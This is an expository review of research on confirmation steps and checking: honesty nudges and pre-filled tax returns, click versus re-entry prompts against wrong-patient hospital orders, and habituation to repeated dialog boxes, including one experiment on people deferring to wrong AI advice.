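California's Franchise Tax Board, which collects the state's income tax, worked with a tax software company on a trial. Kennedy, Linos and colleagues (2020) report results for 11,557 filers in *2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge*. After entering their address, a randomly chosen 47% saw a statement that they were responsible for completing the return honestly and accurately, with a box to tick. They could continue without ticking it, so it was a reminder, not strictly a confirmation step. Fewer than one in 200 opened the accompanying explanation.

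The reminder had no detectable effect on income reported or tax owed. The main estimate was imprecise because a few filers had very high incomes, and it did not rule out an increase of up to about $100 on an average tax bill of $1,135. When Kennedy and colleagues capped the extreme values, they could rule out an increase of $15 or more. This is much stronger evidence that the reminder had little or no effect, but they had not planned the adjustment in advance, and it could hide an effect confined to people with high incomes.

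A far larger trial in Guatemala, reported in *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues, 2017), did require an action from filers. It covered 627,242 taxpayers, who filed 3.2 million declarations. Before reaching the form, every filer had to copy distorted characters from a picture, a standard test to keep out automated programs. One group also had to type their name under a promise to fill out the form honestly. Five other groups saw messages or questions about public services, penalties or their own honesty, and a control group saw only the picture.

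None of the six additions had a significant effect on the tax people declared the first time they took part, for any of the four taxes studied. The researchers calculated that they needed at least 60,087 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2% rise, and they ended up with nearly 90,000.

Precision varied greatly between taxes. Small businesses paying value added tax made up about three-quarters of the sample, and for them the 95% confidence interval excludes the honesty declaration causing a rise of more than about 1.2%. For the other three taxes, the upper limits are roughly 2.5%, 9% and 50%, so the last two results provide little information.

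When Kettle and colleagues included repeat filings and combined all four taxes, the declaration performed best of the six additions, with an estimated rise of 3.9% and a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 8%. They had not originally planned this analysis, and they call the result far from conclusive.

They suspect that the setting explains the failures, since none of the six additions worked. Filers may have treated the pop-up as an obstacle to reaching the form. It was also separate from the figures they were about to enter, and typing a name may mean less than signing by hand. People who file in Guatemala may also already be more honest than average, since the authorities there rarely punish those who don't.

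Both trials mainly measured amounts declared, so they could miss an improvement in accuracy. If a reminder leads some people to correct understated income and others to claim forgotten deductions, the average may not change. In Guatemala, the researchers had no audits to check the returns against.

California's Franchise Tax Board checks returns for errors after people file them, which provided some evidence about accuracy. The most common error concerned withholding, the tax that employers had already deducted from wages. The board finds it by comparing the return with what employers reported to the state's Employment Development Department. This error was about 0.38 percentage points less frequent among filers who saw the reminder, a fall of 44%. Kennedy and colleagues urge caution because the error affected fewer than 1% of returns and they had examined many outcomes. The total number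 of errors that the board flagged barely differed between the groups, but the estimate is so imprecise that the reminder could have cut errors by a quarter or increased them by nearly as much.

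## Why people check less when an error favours them

The tick boxes, reminders and declarations in these trials did not change how much a filer would gain or lose by correcting an error. Let *q* be the chance that a check turns up an error, *g* the reviewer's own gain from correcting it, and *e* the effort of checking, expressed in money. For a reviewer who cares only about their own payoff, checking is worthwhile when:

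*q* × *g* > *e*

Suppose a check takes ten minutes, which the filer values at €5, and has a 4% chance of finding an error. If any error would be a €300 overcharge, the expected gain is 0.04 × €300 = €12, so checking is worth the effort. If it would be a €300 undercharge, checking and correcting it loses the filer €12 on average, plus the €5 of effort. Checking but leaving the error alone loses only the €5, and not checking avoids that loss too.

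This is a case of *asymmetric stakes*, in which the reviewer loses from an error in one direction and gains from an error in the other. A confirmation click might reduce *e* slightly, because the filer is already looking at the page, but correcting the undercharge still costs €300. A large enough risk of a penalty would make correcting it worthwhile, though in the British experiment the chance of an audit would have had to exceed two-thirds. Conscience could also lead the filer to correct it, if they would rather pay €300 than vouch for a false figure.

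Filers usually don't know before checking whether an error favours them. If half the errors in the example are overcharges, a selfish filer still expects to gain €6 by checking, which is enough to justify the effort. That filer will check everything and correct only the overcharges. But a filer who sees from the total that their refund is unexpectedly large can guess that any error is probably in their favour, and then has no financial reason to look further.

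### Not looking, or looking and leaving it

Two people can submit the same understated return, one without reading the income page and the other after noticing that a payment was missing and deciding not to add it.

Response times can identify some people who did not look, because nobody reads twelve entries in two seconds. A long response time is harder to interpret, because people also hesitate when they are tempted to cheat, as the participants who cheated in Mazar and Hawkins's study seem to have done.

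Viewing records help more because they can show whether a filer opened the page with the error, or a list of payments that would have revealed it. Researchers can also ask people afterwards what the return said and whether it was right. Some who knowingly kept an error will deny it, so offering a small payment for remembering the figure may work better than asking whether they were honest.

Researchers can look for evidence that people knowingly leave errors in their favour, without any tracking, by placing overcharges and undercharges of equal size at random in tax returns. Suppose filers correct 60% of the overcharges but only 20% of the undercharges. They must have noticed at least 60% of the overcharges. If undercharges are as easy to notice, they noticed at least 60% of those too, and knowingly left at least 40% in place. This reasoning fails if filers could tell from the total which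 direction the error went and stopped looking.

### Omission bias

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by inaction less harshly than the same harm caused by action. In *Experimental Studies on Tax Compliance Behavior* (a dissertation that includes an earlier version of *Less cheating?*), Müller (2019) applies it to filers who don't correct a pre-filled figure that is too low. In *The making of Homo Honoratus*, Hallsworth and colleagues (2023) add that people may choose not to act because they expect to be blamed less if they do nothing.

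If so, a confirmation step should help, because people must then make a statement instead of staying silent. In an experiment with nearly 40,000 letters, Hallsworth and colleagues tested a similar idea on people in the UK who owed the government for overpaid benefits. The usual letter asked for repayment. Other letters added that the government had previously treated a lack of response as an oversight but would now treat it as an active choice. About 12% of people who got the usual letter repaid within 30 days, compared with about 23% of those who got the new wording.

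This worked, whereas confirmation did nothing for understated returns in the Dutch experiment, because the letters named the debt. Recipients did not have to find an error, and they could no longer claim that they had missed it. A confirmation box on a tax return leaves that excuse available. The new wording may also have sounded like a threat of enforcement, in which case fear of the consequences explains part of the effect.

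Two American studies of pre-filled returns also attribute their results to omission bias. *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance* (Doxey, Lawson and Stinson, 2021) reports two online experiments on a US Senate proposal. *Bucknell's Lawson Studies Benefits of Prefilled Federal Tax Returns* (Ferlazzo, 2021) puts the national sample at more than 1,000 people. Participants complied less than on self-completed returns when the pre-filled return left out undocumented income such as cash tips, and more when it included an estimate of that income. A 2018 conference version, *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Decision Reference Points*, reports the same pattern among 297 experienced taxpayers. Lawson told Ferlazzo, "People might not be inclined to lie, but they might not correct a lie." The published summaries give no effect sizes.

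*Pre-Populated Tax Returns* (Schwebke, Brink and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that people who used a simulated pre-filled return from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, were less compliant than people who used blank IRS software. The difference shrank when participants learned that public opinion favoured both the system and the IRS. People may find it harder to ignore an error made by an institution that others respect.

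Filers may also leave out tips because doing so looks safe. A pre-filled return shows them what the tax authority knows, and the authority probably doesn't know about income the return leaves out. An estimate of the tips makes omitting them look both riskier and more wrong, so the higher compliance in Doxey and colleagues' experiments does not show which of these mattered.

### An experiment with a known audit risk

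In *Tax Reporting Behavior*, Bruner, Jones and colleagues (2015) kept what a pre-filled form revealed separate from the risk of an audit. They told 383 students at two American universities the chance of a full audit in each of 20 rounds, and told those with pre-filled forms that changing an entry would not affect that chance. Participants reported income that the authority already knew about, income that it did not, and a deduction. The authority always checked the income it knew about, and checked the other two items in a full audit.

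The pre-filled forms showed the known income and a standard deduction. A quarter of the time, the deduction was wrong by 200 lab dollars. At a tax rate of 50%, this changed the tax due by 100 lab dollars, or about 13 US cents. Participants who underpaid and faced a full audit owed the missing tax plus a penalty of three times that amount, while those who overpaid got no refund.

These rules give the following average gains, in lab dollars, from correcting the deduction:

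| Chance of a full audit | Deduction too small | Deduction too large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +100 | −60 |
| 30% | +100 | +20 |
| 50% | +100 | +100 |

So a deduction that was too large benefited participants, on average, only when the chance of an audit was 10%, as it was in a quarter of the rounds. Bruner and colleagues expected people to have enough reason to correct both kinds of error.

Compared with blank forms, under-reported tax was 81 lab dollars higher when the pre-filled deduction was too large (standard error 27), but only 2 higher when it was too small (standard error 26). With a correct deduction it was 31 higher, which could be due to chance. The effect of the favourable error itself is therefore closer to 50 (81 minus 31) than to 81, and Bruner and colleagues report no test of the difference between the too-large and correct deductions. They also pooled the audit rates when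 estimating these effects, so their results don't show whether participants kept the error mainly when the audit rate made it profitable.

Omission bias can explain only part of this. The deduction line accounted for about 28 lab dollars of the extra under-reporting, which was not statistically significant. Income unknown to the authority accounted for 63. The form never pre-filled that line, so participants had to enter a false figure themselves to understate it. Under-reporting of this income also rose by 41 lab dollars when the pre-filled deduction was correct, even though participants knew the audit risk was the same. Bruner and colleagues speculate that some participants shifted their evasion to the line the authority had left blank.

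They recommend that an authority err on the side of overstating the tax due. That would avoid encouraging evasion, but people who don't notice the error, like the 28 in the British experiment, would pay too much.

### What participants in Cologne did with wrong values

In Müller's first experiment, 213 participants, mostly students, earned money by solving number puzzles in six rounds. They then filed a return with one income field for each round and paid 25% tax on what they declared. The chance of an audit was 30%, and anyone caught evading had to pay twice the evaded tax. Evading €1 of tax therefore cost 60 cents on average.

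Some participants got a blank return and others a correct one. In the other two groups, three of the six fields understated or overstated income by a random amount of up to 100% of the true figure. The rows for wrong values below cover only those three fields.

| Pre-filled income | Share of true income declared | Fields left unchanged | Fields raised | Fields lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – | – | – |
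| Correct | 88% | 70% | 6% | 24% |
| Too low | 71% | 6% | 67% | 27% |
| Too high | 92% | 7% | 1% | 92% |

Hardly anyone overlooked the errors. Participants changed about 93% of the wrong values, whether the values were too high or too low. They also lowered more than a quarter of the values that were already too low. Neither inattention nor omission bias explains this evasion, because participants actively entered a lower figure.

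But the set-up made errors unusually easy to find. Half the fields were wrong, and participants had instructions to check them. They had also written down their true earnings and could display them by pressing a button. Someone filing a real return with one wrong entry among dozens has much less reason to suspect an error.

Participants in Cologne corrected large errors in their favour more than small ones. When a pre-filled value was more than 50% too low, they raised it by an average of 51% of true income. For smaller errors, the average change was close to zero, and Müller concludes that people kept these values. This is surprising because a large error costs the most to correct, so a filer who cares only about money should be least willing to correct it.

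Participants changed most of the values that were too low by a small amount, even though the average change was zero. They kept only 6% of all the values that were too low. About half of those errors were small, so even if every unchanged field had a small error, participants kept only about one in eight of the small ones. The rest must have included increases and decreases that roughly cancelled out. Perhaps many participants had in mind an amount of evasion they found acceptable, and moved the figure towards it from above or below.

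Moral views seem to matter too. Müller found the differences between the forms among participants who most strongly rejected tax cheating, but no significant differences among the others. This suggests that a favourable error can weaken the restraint of people who normally object to cheating, while the others are less restrained to begin with. However, participants answered the question about cheating after filing, so how they filed may have influenced their answers.

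### Where the experiments disagree

These studies had different results on whether compliance is lower on a pre-filled return that errs in the filer's favour than on a blank one. Doxey and colleagues found that it was, as did Fonseca and Grimshaw, but in Cologne compliance was about the same on both. In Müller's second experiment, 158 people received returns with half the fields pre-filled. Compliance on the wrongly pre-filled fields was no different from compliance on the blank ones, whether the errors favoured the filer or not.

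The results also differ for pre-filled values that were too high. Returns with these values had lower compliance than blank ones in the Dutch experiment, but higher compliance in Müller's first experiment. One reason may be how compliance was measured. The Dutch researchers counted correct reports, while Müller averaged the share of income that people declared, so a participant who overlooked an excessive value and overpaid raised the average. This can't explain the whole difference, because Müller's participants in Cologne lowered 92% of the excessive values. They had their true earnings beside them, which may have made those values easier to reject.

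### When somebody else bears the error

An employee who reviews other people's cases does the work of checking, but a missed error affects the patient, claimant or customer. The employee's own *g* therefore depends on whether anyone traces the error back to them.

Suppose 2% of items are wrong, and each error costs a claimant €500. A one-minute check costs €0.50 of the reviewer's time and finds every error, saving claimants €10 on average. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that someone traces a missed error to the reviewer, who would pay €200 to avoid the consequences. The check is then worth only €0.20 to the reviewer (0.02 × 0.05 × €200), less than the €0.50 it costs. The employer would have to trace at least one missed error in eight to make the check worthwhile for the reviewer.

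Many reviewers check anyway, because they care about the people affected or about doing the job properly. But they too can have more to lose from one decision than from another. A claimant who receives too little is likely to complain, while one who receives too much probably won't, so reviewers hear mostly about underpayments. Disagreeing with a prepared decision can also mean writing an explanation or arguing with a colleague, whereas agreeing spreads the blame if the decision turns out to be wrong.

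### Whether higher stakes lead to better checking

An obvious remedy is to make errors matter more to the reviewer. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), participants examined computer-generated "X-rays" of imaginary creatures and decided whether each had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images again in a different order with advice from an AI system. The advice was right for 28 images and wrong for 12.

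The low-stakes group expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group expected £4.50, which would shrink below 90% and disappear at 75%. Accepting all the AI's advice would have produced an accuracy of 70%, so the high-stakes group had a strong financial reason not to do that. Everyone eventually received £4.50. Johnson also told the high-stakes group that the disease was life-threatening, and the low-stakes group that it was mild.

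With AI advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong. This result contradicts Johnson's hypothesis, based on earlier research, that higher stakes make people scrutinise advice more critically.

The evidence is limited. Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed 52, of whom 24 faced low stakes and 28 high stakes. The increase in wrong answers had an effect size of *r* = 0.27, which corresponds to a p-value of about .05 in a sample of this size. When participants first answered correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, the median participant kept the correct answer in 42% of cases at low stakes and 33% at high stakes, but this difference was not significant (p = .054).

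Even the extra time is uncertain. Johnson calls it significant and gives an effect size of 0.44 standard deviations. But by the usual formula, a difference of that size between groups of 24 and 28 people has a p-value of about .12, which would not normally count as significant.

The paper's abstract also states that participants deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but Johnson's statistical model supports a weaker claim. At low stakes, each additional standard deviation of decision time was associated with roughly triple the odds that participants kept a correct answer against wrong advice. High stakes multiplied that odds ratio by 0.32, to 0.99, which means that taking longer was associated with almost no change in those odds.

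Both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that the stakes were much higher. An experiment of this size also has an 80% chance of detecting a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, but a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. It therefore can't rule out that higher stakes moderately improve accuracy.

Still, extra effort might not help. Johnson suggests that the difficulty of the images made participants doubt their own judgement, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI. Higher stakes give a reviewer more reason to look, but someone who can't tell a healthy creature from a sick one will not learn to by looking at the same image for longer.

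## One click against retyping in hospital ordering systems

The people in Johnson's experiment often could not tell which images showed disease. But a doctor who orders a drug in the wrong patient's record knows who the drug is for, so they can spot the mistake by reading the name on the screen. They also gain nothing by leaving it uncorrected.

Adelman (2023), in *One Catastrophic Error Led to a Career Preventing Wrong Patient Ordering Errors*, describes a case from his time as a hospital doctor. A resident clicked on the wrong patient in the electronic record and ordered methadone meant for a 35-year-old man for an elderly woman with an irregular heartbeat and bronchitis. A pharmacist approved the order, and a trainee nurse gave the woman the drug. Staff found her unresponsive several hours later and moved her to intensive care.

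In systems like this one, the patient's identity works much like a pre-filled value. The name comes from whichever record is open, and the order goes to that patient unless the clinician switches records.

### Counting wrong-patient orders

Hospitals used to rely on staff to report these errors, and few did. According to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet*, voluntary reports from 120 institutions over seven months averaged nine wrong-patient orders each. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched the ordering system's own records instead. Their *retract-and-reorder* measure counts an event when:

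- a clinician places an order for a patient;
- the same clinician withdraws it within 10 minutes;
- the same clinician places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

The researchers phoned clinicians soon after such events and confirmed that 170 of 223, or 76.2% (95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%), were wrong-patient orders. They estimated that clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* reports that the rate was 58 per 100,000 orders and that one clinician in six had made the error at least once.

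The other quarter of the events were false alarms. For example, a doctor might cancel a duplicate order and then happen to order the same thing for the next patient. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, cite another study that confirmed only 66.7% of events.

### Errors the measure misses

The measure would not have counted the methadone order, because nobody withdrew it. It includes only errors that clinicians quickly catch themselves. It excludes an error if a pharmacist or nurse stops the order, if the clinician notices only after 15 minutes, or if the clinician cancels the order without placing it again for another patient.

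This makes it harder to interpret a fall in the count. If *W* is the number of wrong-patient orders and *s* is the share that clinicians withdraw and re-enter in time, then:

events counted = *W* × *s*

Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong-patient orders and catch 80 of them in this way. A confirmation click then prevents 10 of the 100 errors, but clinicians who have confirmed the name are a little less likely to look again afterwards, so *s* falls from 80% to 75%. The count of caught errors falls by about 16%, from 80 to 67.5, while the number of uncaught errors rises from 20 to 22.5. These numbers are invented, and a prompt could instead make clinicians more watchful after ordering, in which case *s* would rise and the count would understate the benefit.

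In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) defend the use of near misses by arguing that they have the same causes as harmful errors and are up to 100 times more common. A trial of an order screen that counted only harmful errors would need an impractical number of clinicians. The argument about causes is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether a prompt changes how often clinicians notice an error afterwards. Garrod and colleagues found very little research on how clinicians notice these errors. The National Quality Forum, which endorses healthcare quality measures in the United States, endorsed the near-miss measure in 2015. When the forum later reviewed the endorsement, one committee member thought the measure's link to orders that reach patients was unclear.

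Retract-and-reorder is still the most widely used way to count wrong-patient orders. Spector and colleagues note that the federal office for health information technology and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommend it for monitoring. They also propose similar measures for wrong doses and other errors. Adelman co-wrote the paper, and the field is small. All 15 papers in Garrod and colleagues' review came from the United States, and many shared authors.

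### The trial of a click and retyping

Adelman and colleagues used the measure in a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011. They assigned clinicians to a confirmation click, re-entry or neither. In the click group, the patient's name, sex and age appeared when the clinician opened the order screen, and the clinician clicked once to proceed. In the re-entry group, the order screen stayed blocked until the clinician typed the patient's initials, sex and age.

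The trial covered 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports a total of 3,281,544 orders, or about 3.6 per session.

| Group | Odds of an event compared with no step (95% confidence interval) | Illustration: wrong-patient orders per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation step | 1 | 58 |
| Confirmation click | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | About 49 (42 to 57) |
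| Re-entry | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71) | About 34 (29 to 41) |

The last column applies the trial's results to the 2009 rate. For an event this rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same, so the 16% reduction for the click and the 41% reduction that Columbia University reports for re-entry give:

58 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 49

58 × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 34

This is only an illustration, because the 2009 rate is per order while the trial compared sessions.

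The click reduced the errors counted, though the true reduction could be as small as 2% or as large as 28%. Re-entry reduced errors more than the click did. The two confidence intervals do not overlap, and a rough test on the published figures gives a p-value of about .005 for the difference between the two effects. Because clinicians were randomly assigned to their groups, differences in workload or experience are unlikely to explain it.

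### Why a click helped

Spector and colleagues separate planning errors, in which the clinician intends the wrong action, from execution errors, in which the clinician intends the right action but carries it out wrongly. Ordering in the wrong record is normally an execution error, or slip. Interviews held soon after wrong-patient orders traced 80.6% of them to interruptions and only 10.6% to clicking a neighbouring name on a list. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that clinicians switch records to deal with an interruption and sometimes stay in the wrong one when they then place an order.

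A prompt that appears when the order screen opens is well timed to catch this mistake. The person ordering has to look at the name, detect the error and correct it. Detecting it is easy because the name either is or isn't the intended patient's, and correcting it only means opening another record. The mistake happens because people don't look, and a click can prompt them to.

About five in six of the errors still occurred. If reading the name would have revealed the mistake, most clinicians about to make one must have clicked without taking in the name. These clinicians probably weren't typical of everyone who clicked, since most had just been interrupted.

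An identity prompt also addresses only a small part of what goes wrong in ordering. Spector and colleagues report that clinicians in one large health system withdrew 385,965 orders within 30 minutes in 2018. Of these, 11,537 were wrong-patient events, while in 112,114 cases the clinician reordered for the same patient with a changed detail, such as the dose or frequency. Some of those changes corrected slips, but others followed new test results or a gap in the clinician's knowledge. A doctor with the wrong dose in mind will confirm it in good faith, much as people in the British expenses experiment confirmed categories they had misunderstood.

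### Why retyping helped more

A clinician who types a patient's details from memory enters those of the patient they have in mind. If the open record belongs to a different patient, the details won't match, which exposes the error before an order exists. A click can't expose this error because it is the same whichever patient the clinician has in mind. Retyping also fails to expose it if the clinician copies the details from the screen.

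Retyping also takes longer than clicking, and the delay itself may prevent some errors. Adelman and colleagues did not include a group that had to wait just as long without typing, so their trial can't separate the effect of typing from the effect of the delay.

*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016) puts the time for re-entry in that trial at 6.6 seconds. At 3.6 orders per session, 100,000 orders would involve about 27,500 re-entries, which would take clinicians about 50 hours. In the illustration above, re-entry prevents about 24 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, so clinicians spend roughly two hours on re-entry for each error prevented. The click prevents only about nine, so it would have to take less than about 2.6 seconds to use less time per error prevented than re-entry does.

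### A delay before the click

A system can also lengthen the pause without requiring typing. Robert Green and colleagues tried this in five emergency departments in New York City. At the start of each ordering session, clinicians saw a dialog asking them to confirm the patient's identity, and they had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm it.

Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers did not randomise clinicians but compared the four months after the change with the period before it, using a parallel group to check that errors were not falling anyway. This is weaker evidence than the trial's, because something else in the emergency departments might have changed at the same time. The reduction falls between those for the plain click and for re-entry. That would make sense if the pause itself helps, but emergency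 departments differ too much from whole hospitals for the comparison to show that it does.

The dialog added an average of 2.1 minutes per shift, or 1.5 hours of physician time for each error averted. This is less than the two hours estimated for re-entry, mainly because the error was more than three times as common in these departments as in the hospitals where the rate was 58 per 100,000.

Whether preventing an error is worth 1.5 physician hours depends on how many of those errors would have reached a patient. The measure includes only orders that the clinician would have withdrawn within minutes anyway. If near misses are 100 times as common as errors that reach patients (the upper end of Spector and colleagues' range) and the dialog reduces both in proportion, preventing one error from reaching a patient takes about 150 physician hours. That could still be worthwhile for a mistaken dose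 of methadone but probably isn't for a duplicate blood test, which is an argument for requiring re-entry only for dangerous orders.

### Retyping in a Bronx emergency department

Lombardi and colleagues introduced re-entry in one emergency department in the Bronx, requiring clinicians to type the patient's initials and year of birth before placing an order. This took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds once they were used to it.

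During an eight-week pilot, wrong-patient events fell by 35%, from about six a week to four. The project compared the department only with its own past, and with so few events, chance could account for much of the change. The department's share of all such events in the health system also fell, from 37% to 19%. If these figures cover the same weeks, events elsewhere rose from about 10 a week to 17, so something other than re-entry was evidently affecting the counts.

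The result is more believable because it is close to the 41% in the randomised trial, but by itself it adds little support for re-entry.

### Photographs and clearer names

Hospitals can make the wrong record easier to recognise without interrupting anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) covers a Boston emergency department that began photographing patients at registration and showing the picture at the top of the record. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) covers the use of photographs for inpatients at three children's hospitals.

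| | Boston emergency department | Children's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Compared | 2,558,746 orders | 3,414,770 ordering sessions |
| Share with a photograph | 23.3% | About 17% |
| Odds of an event with a photograph, before adjustment | 28% lower | 48% lower |
| Odds after adjustment for patient, clinician and setting | 43% lower (95% CI 39% to 48%) | 40% lower (95% CI 25% to 52%) |

These reductions are as large as the one from re-entry, and clinicians spend no extra time. But patients were not chosen at random to be photographed, so those with pictures may have been less prone to mix-ups for other reasons.

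In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians also made fewer wrong-patient orders for them. That difference would make photographs look less useful than they are, which is why the estimate grew after adjustment. The estimate also depends on whether one counts orders or ordering sessions. If a doctor places ten orders in the wrong record, counting orders treats one mistake as ten. When Salmasian and colleagues counted sessions, the adjusted reduction was 35%.

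The bias at the children's hospitals probably ran the other way. Staff did not photograph babies under six months old, and wrong-patient orders are especially common in newborn intensive care. Rzewnicki and colleagues adjusted for age and for intensive care, but they assumed that risk changes steadily with each year of age, which could miss a sharp difference in the first few months. Some of the apparent benefit of photographs may therefore come from the absence of young babies in the photographed group.

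Those babies need a different remedy, since newborns look alike and often have temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". A 50-bed newborn unit added the mother's first name, so the same two babies became "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, again in a before-and-after comparison.

Photographs and distinctive names make clinicians more likely to notice a mistake when they glance at the screen, whereas a confirmation click is only meant to make them look. A hospital could do both by putting a photograph in the confirmation dialog, though none of these studies tested that.

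### From the evidence to hospital guidelines

Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to one open record or up to four, and found that the one-record limit did not reduce wrong-patient orders. Experts had advised hospitals to adopt this limit because interruptions and switching between records seem to cause most of these errors. Weatherford and colleagues add that clinicians elsewhere got round such limits by using a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth, which creates new risks.

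The American federal safety guide for electronic records has since dropped the one-record limit. According to Weatherford and colleagues, its 2024 revision grades photographs "strong", meaning that studies have associated them with improvements. The revision's 14 recommended practices do not list a confirmation click or re-entry separately, although re-entry has better evidence, from a randomised trial. One reason may be that the reviewers searched only for work published after 2016. The earlier guide did recommend verifying the patient's identity when ordering, and Adelman writes that Epic, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic records, then built a verification alert into its system.

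Clinicians in hospitals that use such an alert will see it for years. In the 2013 trial, clinicians averaged about 224 ordering sessions each over roughly half a year, but the published result is a single average for the whole period, so we can't tell whether the click became less effective with repetition. Green and colleagues followed their emergency departments for longer. Wrong-patient orders there fell by 30% at first and were still about 25% below their starting level two years after the dialog appeared. Clinicians may have paid slightly less attention as the dialog became familiar (habituation), but a change that small could also be due to new staff or chance.

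## Automatic clicking under repetition and time pressure

To test directly whether people stop reading a familiar prompt, researchers can show them the same prompt many times, change what it says, and count how many notice.

### How a prompt becomes a habit

Suppose a clerk confirms 40 payments a day in a box that always has the same wording and the OK button on the right. At first the clerk reads the payee and the amount. But the payments are nearly always correct and clicking OK never causes trouble, so after a few weeks the clerk clicks it as soon as the box appears.

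*Quantifying the Impact of Making and Breaking Interface Habits* (Garaialde, Bowers and colleagues) describes this kind of habit as a fast, automatic response to a stable cue. Each repetition strengthens the link between cue and response in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things. Eventually the person can respond without working out what the situation requires.

*Habituation* is a related process, in which a person's response to a prompt weakens as they see it repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, draws on a theory that people form a mental model of something they have seen, unconsciously compare later sightings with it, and pay less attention when the two match. In the earlier formula, habit and habituation both lower *a*, the chance that the reviewer looks at the item.

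Garaialde and colleagues measured how quickly such habits form in a laboratory experiment with 19 people. In each trial, participants saw one of two pictures, such as a lion, and pressed the left or right arrow key to show which side of the screen had the correct name. For the first 80 trials, the names switched sides at random. For the next 80, each name stayed on one side, so people could answer from the picture without reading. The names then moved at random again, without warning.

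In a longer experiment, 18 people received about five similar tasks a day on their own phones. They had to read the name of an object in a dialog and tap the matching picture. Each phase lasted at least 22 days. The researchers analysed only 12 participants, because the others dropped out or completed too few tasks in the first phase.

| | Random positions | Fixed positions | Random again |
|---|---|---|---|
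| Laboratory: average response time | 1.16 s | 0.72 s | 1.18 s |
| Laboratory: correct answers | 93.8% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| Phones: average response time | 2.49 s | 2.11 s | 2.41 s |
| Phones: correct answers | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% |

People became faster when the positions were fixed and slowed again when the positions were not fixed, so general practice can't explain the gain in speed. Accuracy also improved in the laboratory but did not change significantly on the phones.

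In most software this is helpful, since people save time without making more mistakes. A confirmation step is different because its purpose is to make people read. The experiments also don't show how many people would notice a wrong value in a familiar box. Names that switch sides are a visible change, but a payment to the wrong account appears in the same box and with the same button as a payment to the right one.

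### Who notices when the message changes

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) measured whether people noticed a change in a dialog they had answered repeatedly. They asked online workers to answer as many pop-up dialogs as they could in five minutes. Each dialog had a status line that counted the dialogs answered so far, and "yes" was the only available answer. After a while the status line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The researchers counted how many people did so the first time they were shown the instruction.

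The instruction was easy to understand, and participants who followed it would receive full pay for less work. Anyone who kept clicking "yes" had therefore most likely not read the instruction.

The researchers compared the plain dialog with several designs meant to draw attention to the status line. In all, 872 people finished the experiment.

| Design | Median repetitions before the change | Noticed at first sight | Median time on the last dialog before the change |
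|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 54 | 14% | 1.1 s |
| Plain dialog, fewer repetitions | 22 | 13% | 1.1 s |
| High-contrast colours | 50 | 15% | 1.0 s |
| Moving highlight and a forced wait | 15 | 59% | 7.5 s |
| Moving highlight and text that reappears gradually | 15 | 56% | 7.4 s |
| Moving the mouse across the text | 17 | 58% | 5.1 s |
| Retyping the text | 6 | 73% | 15.9 s |

By the end of the repetitions, people dismissed the plain dialog in about a second, and six in seven missed the change. Brighter colours made almost no difference. The designs that worked all stopped people from clicking "yes" until they had waited or done something with the text.

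The comparison somewhat favors the slower designs because they left time for fewer repetitions. People who retyped the text had seen a median of only six dialogs before the change. Cutting the plain dialog to 22 repetitions did not help, but no group saw it only six times.

A year later, *Harder to Ignore?* by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions. With the plain dialog, the share of people who responded to the change fell to about a third as repetitions increased. It did not fall with the two designs that made people interact with the text by retyping it or moving the mouse across it.

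That result only partly survived a repeat of the experiment. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, used the original software to test the plain dialog and the mouse movement again. These percentages are calculated from the counts they give for both studies:

| Repetitions | Plain, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Mouse movement, 2014 | Mouse movement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 28% | 58% | 55% |
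| 3 | 40% | 22% | 58% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 15% | 55% | 37% |

In 2019 the mouse movement's effectiveness fell from 55% to 37% with repetition (p of about .015 in a simple test on the counts). After 20 repetitions, it still worked more than twice as well as the plain dialog. Busse and colleagues did not retest retyping, so the evidence that retyping resists habituation comes only from the original team.

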